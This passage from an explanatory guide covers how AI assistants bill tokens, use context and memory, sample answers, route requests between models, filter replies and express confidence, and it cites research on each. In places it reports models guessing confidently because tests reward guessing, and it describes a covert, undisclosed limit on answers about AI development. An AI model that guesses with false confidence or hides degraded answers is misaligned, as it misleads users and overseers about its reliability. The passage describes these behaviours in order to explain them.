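Users can check only part of such a bill. They can paste visible text into a token counter, but even that doesn't settle the number, since "lowest" could be split into low + est or six single letters. They can't paste hidden reasoning, because they never see it. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) therefore called for audits, and researchers have proposed several. *CoIn* (2025) would have an outside auditor check the reasoning tokens against records that the company commits to in advance. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) would estimate whether the number is reasonable. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues tested three auditing methods in *Token Inflation* (2026) and concluded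 that existing audits can discourage overcharging but cannot guarantee an accurate bill, because the company supplies the evidence. They tested what a dishonest company could do and did not show that any company does it. Companies should state on their pricing pages that the count is their own measurement.

### What fills the context

Suppose the shop's assistant has a context window of 128,000 tokens. The system prompt might take 2,000 of them, its tool descriptions 3,000, the passage from the returns policy 1,000 and some stored notes about the customer 500. The question about the boots takes about a dozen. If the customer uploads a 60-page warranty document, that could add 40,000 more.

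Users can easily blame the model for problems caused by something in its context. If the system prompt includes an instruction not to discuss competitors, a customer who asks whether a pair of boots is cheaper elsewhere will get a refusal without seeing the reason. If the context includes an outdated policy page, the model can use the page correctly and still give a wrong answer.

The context may not include all of an uploaded file. Some products search a long document and add only the passages that seem to match the question. This works for "What does the warranty say about soles?" but can fail for "How often does the warranty mention soles?", because the model may have received only some of the passages that mention them.

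Even when the whole text fits, the model may not use it reliably. In Dai and Fan's study, models lost count far below their advertised context limits. Larni and colleagues gave models documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between two character positions. With four worked examples, the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time. Few users need this task, but the result is a good reason not to promise that an assistant "knows" everything in a file just because the file fits in its context.

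### When the context is full

The limit covers both the text the software sends and the reply. Microsoft (2023) gave the example of the early ChatGPT 3.5, which had a limit of 4,096 tokens. If the conversation already took up 3,000, the reply could be no longer than about 1,000. Limits are now much higher, but a long conversation with several files can still reach them.

A developer who sends too much text directly to a model may get an error. The designers of a chat product have to choose whether the software stops the conversation, drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary. If it drops messages, the assistant may ask again for an order number the customer gave an hour ago. A summary can also omit the number, even if it keeps the general story.

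The screen usually still shows the whole conversation, so the customer has no reason to suspect that the model now receives only half of it. A notice at the point where the software cut or summarized the text would help: "The assistant no longer has the messages above this line. Repeat anything it still needs."

### What memory features keep

A teacher can show that telling a chatbot something doesn't retrain it. With memory turned off, the teacher tells the chatbot the name of the mayor of an invented town and asks for it later in the same chat. The chatbot will normally give the right name, because the earlier message is still in the context. If the teacher asks again in a new chat, the chatbot has the same weights but not the earlier message, so it can only guess.

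With memory turned on, the second chat may produce the name too. The software has only copied a stored note into the new context, so this isn't retraining either. Lin recommends asking where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it, which is a better question than whether the model "remembers me".

ChatGPT has two memory settings. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that saved memories are details the user has asked ChatGPT to remember, while the chat-history setting lets it use earlier conversations. ChatGPT does not keep every detail of those conversations, and what it uses from them can change over time.

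OpenAI's examples of memories are a name, a favourite colour and a liking for Thai food. Stored memories can be much more personal. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes one recording that a user "has a fear of failure", particularly about career decisions. A user who has read only OpenAI's examples would probably not expect that, so a help page should include at least one sensitive example.

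*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) asked people how they thought memory works in products that store text and retrieve it later. Many said they didn't know. Some thought memory was an extension of the training data or something that actively processes information. Others thought it lasted for only one conversation, so they started a new chat to clear it. That works if the product stores nothing between chats, but otherwise old details can come back.

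The clinic receptionist could keep patients' information separate by opening a new chat for each patient. If the clinic's assistant has a memory feature, a new chat is not enough, and the clinic should turn the feature off or keep a separate memory for each patient.

Deleting a detail can take several steps. According to OpenAI, it may be stored in saved memories, in current or archived chats, in files or in connected apps. Turning off the chat-history setting schedules the remembered information for deletion within 30 days but leaves the original chats in place. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. "Delete this memory" is therefore a poor button label if the user must also delete the chat the memory came from.

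### Ways to show what the system reads

| Display | Example | What it leaves out | How a user might notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counter | OpenAI's Tokenizer | Everything the user didn't paste in, including the system prompt and hidden reasoning | The bill is higher than the count suggests |
| Context meter | The /context command in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent | Whether the model makes good use of the text, and what an earlier summary lost | The agent asks for something it already had, while the meter shows free space |
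| Memory page | ChatGPT's list of saved memories | Information drawn from past chats | A reply mentions a personal detail that is not on the list |
| Published system prompt | Anthropic's prompts for its Claude apps | Tool descriptions and text added for particular features | The assistant follows a rule that the published text doesn't contain |

A token counter is useful for someone estimating a bill, but it would only distract the shop's customers. The counter has to use the model's own tokenizer, since different tokenizers give different counts for the same text.

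Context meters suit long jobs, where the user has to decide whether to continue or start again. Claude Code's meter breaks the total down by kind of content, so a programmer can see, for example, that tool descriptions take up a large share and remove some. A single percentage would show only that space is short. Neither kind of meter shows how reliably the model will use the content in its context. A user who sees a meter at 40% may be overconfident if they think it means 60% of the model's ability is left.

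Of the four, a memory page is probably the most useful to ordinary users, because they can recognize a wrong or unwanted entry and do something about it. The main danger is that users will assume the list shows everything the company keeps. The company could put a note at the top of the page, "This list does not include your past chats, which the assistant may also use", with a link to the setting that controls them. The company can test the page by asking users to remove one fact completely and then checking whether the assistant can still produce it.

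A published system prompt mostly helps auditors, journalists and curious users, since few customers will read several pages of instructions. It can show how a company works around a weakness. Anthropic's prompts for older Claude models included an instruction to number letters one by one when counting them, but the prompts for Claude 4 and later don't. Readers can't confirm that the published text is what the software sends, even by asking the model, as Willison did. The published prompt also doesn't cover products that other companies build on Claude. If the shop's assistant ran on Claude, the rule against discussing competitors would be in the shop's own prompt. The shop could tell customers about that rule in one sentence: "This assistant can only discuss products we sell."

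## Explaining how an answer is chosen: probabilities, training and routing

Two customers can ask the shop's assistant the same question, with the same policy page in its context, and get different answers. Sampling is the usual reason, but the software may also have sent their questions to different models. Customers usually can't tell which happened. Asking again may help if the cause was an unlucky sample, but not if every request goes to a weaker model.

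### From scores to a chosen token

The model computes a score for every token that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z is a token's score, e is about 2.718, and T is a setting called temperature. The formula divides each score by the temperature, raises e to the result, and divides that by the total for all tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1.

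Suppose the reply so far is "You have", and the scores are 2.0 for "30 days", 1.0 for "14 days" and 0.0 for "60 days". (A real tokenizer would probably split each of these into several tokens, and the model would also score thousands of others.) At temperature 1, raising e to the power of each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of "30 days" is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or about 67%.

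| Temperature | "30 days" | "14 days" | "60 days" | Chance that three customers all get "30 days" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 65% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 29% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 13% |

The last column shows the probability that all three customers are told "30 days". At temperature 1 this is about 0.665 × 0.665 × 0.665, or 0.29, so at least one customer usually gets a different answer, even though "30 days" is the clear favourite.

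Temperature changes how often the model picks its most likely answer, but not which answer is most likely. If the shop's real limit is 14 days and the search missed the policy page, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of wrong answers from 76% to 88%. A settings page that labels a low temperature "more accurate" would therefore mislead the shop's staff, while "more consistent" would be correct.

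### Variation at temperature 0

Sampling divides each token's score by the temperature. Division by zero is undefined, so at temperature 0 the software simply picks the token with the highest score. The same context should then always produce the same reply, but in practice it may not.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the sums. Willison (2025) quotes research by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this as the main cause of the variation, because batch size changes with the load on the servers. If "30" and "14" have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different number. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports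 that the token probabilities developers receive usually vary between identical requests.

The model may also have changed since the last request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that temperature 0 reduces variation within one version of a model but doesn't guarantee that the provider still runs that version. Developers who requested "deepseek-chat" from the Chinese company DeepSeek got a succession of models under that name, across ten documented releases in 19 months.

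The shop therefore shouldn't promise identical answers based on a temperature setting. If every customer must see the same return period, ordinary software should copy it from the policy into the reply.

### What the probabilities measure

A probability of 67% for "30 days" is the chance that the software picks that text at that point, not the chance that the shop accepts returns for 30 days. Changing the temperature changes this probability but not the shop's policy. The model can give "30 days" a high probability even if the policy was in neither its training data nor its input.

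In pretraining, the model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. A pretrained model given "How long do I have to return the boots I bought?" might continue with more customer questions, as a page of questions would. The company then trains it further on example requests and replies, and on judgments of which replies are better. This post-training also changes which continuations are probable, so the scores in the boots example partly reflect what the company rewarded.

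Post-training can also make probabilities a worse guide to accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred replies, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right. Afterwards, they matched less closely. These probabilities are different from the confidence an assistant states in words.

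### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining. A model that generates only true statements must, in effect, be able to tell true statements from false ones. This is fairly easy for spelling, which has patterns to learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, and each correct date has 364 equally plausible wrong ones. The researchers turn a model into a true-or-false classifier by checking whether the probability it gives a statement is above a threshold. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of misclassifying statements, apart from correction terms that are small in cases like the birthday example.

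The proof also gives an estimate of how often a model will get arbitrary facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often. The history student should therefore check a minor figure's dates more carefully than a famous one's.

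Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns more on average (0.1 points) than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

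"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. An answer with a 67% chance of being right would then score 0.67 − 0.33 × 9, or about −2.3 on average, so the model does better by saying that it doesn't know, which scores zero. An answer with a 95% chance of being right would score about half a point on average.

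*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. If so, companies can only manage such errors and warn people about them. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could avoid false statements by saying "I don't know" to everything else. The two groups disagree partly because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know", while Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods.

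*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) offers a third explanation, arguing that the people who rate replies during post-training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so the model learns to sound sure. If that is right, new scoring rules for public tests would help only partly, and companies would also have to change what their raters reward. Three of the four people who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI, which controls its own post-training but not most public tests.

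Users don't need to know which explanation is best, only that the assistant may guess.

### Planning ahead

For each token it produces, a model carries out a large computation on the whole context, and this computation can include information about words that will come much later. People who learn that a model produces one token at a time sometimes wrongly conclude that nothing beyond the next token can influence its choice.

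Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time. Any way of assigning probabilities to whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, so the fact that a model produces one word at a time doesn't show whether it prepared for later words.

To settle it, researchers have to look inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". They found internal activity linked to "rabbit" before the model began writing that line. When they suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and when they added activity linked to "green", it ended the line with "green".

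These interventions are stronger evidence than the activity alone, because changing the planned last word also changed the words leading up to it. The experiment covered only short poems written by one model, which has since been superseded, and the method gives only an approximate picture of the model's computation. It shows that a model can plan ahead while generating text token by token, but not that it plans every reply. A model can also prepare by writing out its reasoning.

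To avoid the "just autocomplete" misconception, a teacher could say, "The model writes one piece at a time, but it can choose a piece to fit where the sentence is going."

### Disputes over which model answers

A product may have several models, and a program called a router can select which one gets each message. Companies use routers to send easy questions to cheap models, hard ones to models that reason for longer, and sensitive ones to stricter models.

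ChatGPT's router became widely known in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reported that the router switched to deeper reasoning when needed. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Fortune that the idea of routing dated from around 2018, and that outsiders couldn't know whether GPT-4 had already used it. Many users found the routing opaque, and the router didn't always pick the most capable model. The same month, according to The Decoder, OpenAI added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes beside "Auto" and brought back the older GPT-4o. Users could see which model had answered by hovering over the Regenerate button.

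In September, users noticed that ChatGPT could switch emotional conversations from GPT-4o to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety router. The router worked message by message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who called the model picker "basically UI theater".

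In October 2025, OpenAI described the router as a way to handle signs of acute distress, developed with guidance from mental health experts. That is a serious reason to switch models, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't show the switch on screen. Naming the model on request helps only users who already suspect a switch.

Removing a router also has drawbacks. In December 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported, citing WIRED, that OpenAI had removed automatic routing for free users and those on the $5 plan. Their default became GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series. This made the choice of model more predictable, but a free user with a hard question no longer got a reasoning model automatically.

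Programmers had a similar complaint in February 2026. When a request to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, looked like risky cybersecurity work, OpenAI was sending it to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged in *Cyber Safety* that legitimate work could trigger the switch, and that so far only a test version of one program notified users of it. In the Hacker News discussion *Ask HN*, a user posted a log of a response that named GPT-5.2.

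In June 2026, Anthropic faced a dispute over limiting Claude Fable 5's answers without switching models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic built safeguards to weaken some answers about developing advanced AI. In one paragraph of a 319-page document, Anthropic disclosed the limits and said users would not see them. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers and developers objected, the company apologized and said it would make the limits visible. A label naming the model would not have revealed the limits, because Claude Fable 5 had written the answers.

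### Refusals and filters

When an assistant refuses a request, the cause may be a rule in the system prompt, the model's post-training or a separate filter. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that the company's automated tools check uploads as well as messages and replies.

A filter can also react to text the user never typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, its checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. If the history student uploads a wartime manual on poison gas and asks only when the manual was published, its contents might trigger a check, and she could easily conclude that asking about dates is forbidden.

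OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra check may delay a reply or stop it from appearing. A notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI thinks the user broke a rule. The notice should include this explanation, because a user who sees only "safety check" may well feel accused.

Developers can get more detail than users see. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response to a blocked request includes a code for the policy area involved. A company that builds on Claude could turn this code into a message such as "A safety filter stopped this reply because the attached file mentions toxic chemicals. You can remove the file and try again." Companies have a reason not to give the exact rule, since people could use it to get round the filter. Naming the general area still tells honest users what to do,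 while revealing much less.

### What companies disclose now

Anthropic now tells users when Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 or the Fable models pass a flagged request to a less capable model. A notice appears in the conversation, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. If users turn automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

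After a switch, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back. Changing back may trigger another switch, because the flagged message is still in the context. Users told only about the first switch would be puzzled by the second.

OpenAI explains how ChatGPT assigns models in general in more detail than which model wrote a particular reply. Its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late November 2026, lists the model behind each thinking level. Subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance move automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking. For users who reach a limit on the ordinary thinking levels, the page says only that ChatGPT may continue with another available model. It doesn't describe a label on each reply showing which model was used. Free users who look up their model may also be confused, because OpenAI's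 October release notes named GPT-6 Luna, while the later help page names GPT-5.6 Luna.

A model's name may not identify its version. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers, seven of which also ran a chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed 13 developers and hosting companies and found that none publicly linked its safety tests to the system it served. An auditor may therefore be unable to confirm that even a detailed safety report describes the chatbot that users see.

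Outsiders have limited ways to check which model they are using. They can detect that a model has changed by repeatedly requesting a single token and comparing its probabilities, but identifying the model that answered is harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that software tests were unreliable, especially when the substitute was similar to the original, and recommended secure hardware that can prove which model is running. Until companies offer something like that, users have to trust the provider's label.

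### Three ways to show users

**Several answers side by side** show sampling directly. If three replies to the boots question read "30 days", "14 days" and "30 days", the customer can see that something needs checking. In *One vs. Many* (2024), Lee, Son and colleagues gave 252 people one or more AI-written passages in answer to a question. When the passages were inconsistent, people considered the AI less capable but understood the information better. The benefit was greater with two passages than with three.

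Agreement between answers can mislead, though. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many D's there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3" every time. The correct answer is one. Showing several answers is useful in a lesson or when a user asks for different wordings. When a customer asks about a return period, the shop's software should check the reply against the policy instead of giving the customer three numbers to choose from.

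**Interactive visualizations** can show the probabilities. Transformer Explainer, which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in a web browser. A student types a sentence, sees the candidates for the next token and moves a slider to change the temperature. This makes the softmax example easier to follow. But the tool shows only a pretrained model, so it doesn't teach students about post-training, search, routers or filters. The 2024 paper left user studies for later, so it offers no evidence on how much lay users learn from the tool.

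**A label naming the model** can tell users when they have been switched to a different one. In *From keywords to semantics* (2025), people who discussed using language models to find datasets said they wanted the version number, the release date and the name of whoever was responsible for the model. This is evidence that some users want a label, but it doesn't show that a label improves their decisions. A customer who reads "Opus 4.8" may not know whether that is better or worse than "Opus 5.5". The label would be more useful with the reason for the switch and its consequence beside it: "A less capable model wrote this reply because a safety check flagged your file. You can switch back for your next message."

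## Showing how certain an answer is and where it comes from

A customer who knows which model wrote "You have 30 days" still has to decide whether to believe it. The shop can help by showing how likely the answer is to be right or by linking to its policy, though either can mislead her.

### Three measures of confidence

Token probabilities are the easiest measure to get, because the model computes them anyway. But they measure how likely a particular wording is, and the customer wants to know whether the claim is right. Suppose the shop runs the boots question ten times and gets "30 days" four times, "thirty days" three times and "14 days" three times. The most common wording makes up 40% of the replies, but 70% give a return period of 30 days.

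Software can estimate a model's confidence in a whole claim by generating several replies and grouping those that mean the same thing. It can also show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability the model gives to "true". Both methods need extra runs of the model and can give high confidence to a wrong answer.

Most users see no measure of a model's certainty except words such as "probably". The model generates these words like the rest of the reply, and nothing guarantees that they match its token probabilities or any estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, cite earlier research that found the confidence models state to be less accurate than confidence read from their probabilities.

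### Calibration

Suppose an assistant marks 100 answers "90% sure". If it is calibrated, about 90 of them are right. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A single wrong answer doesn't show overconfidence, because a calibrated assistant also gets about one in ten of these answers wrong.

Researchers often reduce calibration to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps according to group size:

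$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. If the same assistant also marks 300 answers "60% sure" and 180 of them are right, that group has no gap. The ECE is then 100/400 × 0.20, or 0.05. The average error is only five points, but the gap is 20 points for the answers marked "90% sure", which people are most likely to accept without checking, so an auditor should ask for the figures for each group as well as the average.

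Good calibration doesn't necessarily help users decide which answers to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a system that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. The system is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy, but its right and wrong answers have the same confidence score.

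Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For realistic factual questions, Yona and colleagues found that published values of AUC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 390 of the 750 it would give to 1,000 questions. At an AUC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them.

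Yona and colleagues therefore want models to keep doubtful answers and hedge them. They propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. Developers can test this without knowing the right answer, but a model can be consistently wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 was about how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK". Yona and colleagues accept that only better knowledge can remove such mistakes.

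### What people infer from an answer

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people judge a model's answers from the text alone. In their two main experiments, 301 people in the United States each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects or short trivia questions. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities but did not show it to participants.

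When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates of whether an answer was right had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. The models' internal confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same kinds of question, so it held useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

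The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers also picked questions with a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People might be less overconfident with a current model that is usually right. The experiment is more useful as evidence of how people read fluent text, which has probably changed less than the models have.

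Longer explanations also misled participants. The second experiment varied the length of the explanation and had the model begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Long explanations raised people's confidence more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer. The added length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a negligible difference. A designer who adds three sentences of background to "30 days" may therefore make customers more confident in the answer without helping them judge whether it is right.

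### Hedging and highlighting

The opening words strongly affected participants' confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure" and highest after "I am sure" for all three models. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this selection, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence would help, although no participant used an assistant whose wording always matched. The experiment also didn't compare "I am not sure" with an impersonal phrase such as "it is unclear", so it can't show whether the first person matters.

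On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which were no more accurate when the wording matched, even though their judgement of the model was better. Most had no specialist knowledge. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who reads "I am not sure" needs another place to look, so the shop's assistant should write, "I'm not sure about sale items. The returns page lists them."

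In everyday use, hedges seem to have less effect. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people replied to chatbots in recorded conversations. The ratio of users who asked for support to users who went on without it was 10% higher when the answer contained a hedge. One reason may be that hedges are too common to show users which answers to check. In the Grok conversations, 62% of the answers contained one.

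Designers can also highlight the uncertain words. If the assistant's confidence is high that the boots can be returned but low about how long the customer has to return them, shading the "30" shows the customer what to verify. Shading every low-probability token will also mark harmless choices of wording and miss mistakes that were given a high probability. A confidence estimate for each claim is a better basis for shading than token probabilities.

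*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments on highlighting, which had mixed results. In some, highlighting confidence helped users catch errors. In others, marking uncertain tokens reduced overreliance but often took users more time, and it did not reliably improve their overall ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A simple disclaimer that stayed on screen was also sometimes effective. Because a disclaimer is cheaper to build, a company should test one before it builds highlighting.

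### How often models guess

Tests of factual knowledge now measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs one called AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half the questions it didn't get right, not to half of all the questions.

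In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Claude figures are for maximum effort settings.

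Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Combining it with the other published figures gives the outcomes for 100 questions. Some of the numbers below are calculated this way, and all are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
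| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher guessing rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Fable gets about 21 more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 7 more wrong. On these figures, Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Otherwise, Fable is the better choice.

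A more accurate model doesn't necessarily guess less. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the earlier version of the test, at 57%, but a guessing rate of 86%. It therefore answered about 37 in 100 questions wrongly, compared with about 5 for Carbon, which answered a similar share correctly. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. The guessing rate also depends on a model's settings. Carbon's is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort.

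In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Models have improved since the test began, but its scores would still be misleading on a help page as a product's error rate. The test measures recall, while the shop's assistant can look things up, and its customers ask different questions. The scoring formula also doesn't separate out wrong answers that come with an honest warning, so a model that hedged as Yona and colleagues propose might get no credit for it.

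### Mentioning a source, linking to it and supporting the claim

A customer who reads "According to our returns policy, you have 30 days" in a model's answer can use a link to confirm the number only if it leads to the paragraph on return periods and that paragraph gives 30 days. If the answer names the policy without linking to it, she has nothing to open. A link to the shop's home page doesn't settle the question either.

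Biswas and Lin found that AI assistants mention sources far more often than they give web addresses. They analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Some came from publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the rest from ChatGPT users who had agreed to contribute. The assistant invoked research, reports, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of the answers, but included a written-out web address in 1.33%. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

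Neither percentage is exact. Biswas and Lin found the appeals to authority with a program that matched phrases, and in a small sample only about two-thirds of the matches were correct. Correcting for those errors would lower the 31.9% to about 21%, though the program may also have missed some cases. The figure for web addresses probably understates how often users saw them, because links can be lost when conversations are exported. Perplexity is a search product built around its sources, yet only 0.5% of its exported answers contained an address. When Biswas and Lin also counted sources stored separately from the text, 39.8% of Perplexity's answers with citation-like wording still had no source.

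Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. Checking means asking something like "What is your source?", and challenging means disputing the answer or offering a correction. A language model labeled the replies, and one human reviewer agreed with 89% of the sampled "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones.

This doesn't mean that 28.7% of answers were verified. The records contain no clicks, so a user who opened a link, found the claim supported and continued would count as accepting the answer. Typing "Are you sure?" would count as checking, although the reply came from the same system that made the claim. Conversations that ended after the answer are missing. The rate also varied widely. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

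A company that measures transparency should count mentions of sources separately from usable links. If it adds them together, it can improve its score by having the assistant write "experts agree" more often.

### How links affect judgement

Citations can make people trust an answer more even when the citations give the claim only weak support. Biswas and Lin cite experimental work that found this effect. People may treat the presence of a link as a sign of quality without opening it, which would explain the effect.

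Honest information about sources can help people judge answers better. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of answers, one of which was objectively better, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pairs with truthful notes about where each answer came from, which statements had support, or what was missing. They trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

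However, unlike links, the notes explicitly marked answers that had "no traceable origin", so the result mainly supports labelling unsupported answers. The sample was also small, with only 21 workers, and the six who completed every set of questions made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Participants' comments suggest that they cared about sources on factual questions but dismissed them on matters of opinion. Some preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

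In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the invented assistant Theta, showing sources alone made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but adding an explanation removed most of that benefit. This is a reason for the shop to show "30 days" beside the policy sentence and leave out the paragraph of reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also identified inconsistencies as a sign of an unreliable reply. A customer might notice that the assistant promises 30 days and then gives a deadline two weeks away. Designers shouldn't remove such contradictions by polishing the text, because the error would remain and the customer would lose the clue. But many wrong replies contain no contradiction, so customers can't rely on finding one.

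More detailed sourcing does not always change what people do. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, which splits an AI answer about research papers into separate claims and matches each to evidence in the papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows relevant claims the answer left out. They compared PaperTrail with an ordinary interface in which clicking a citation shows the passage behind it. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used both, each time editing an AI-written text of about 300 words on Mars exploration.

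| Average result | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 = no edits to the AI text) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

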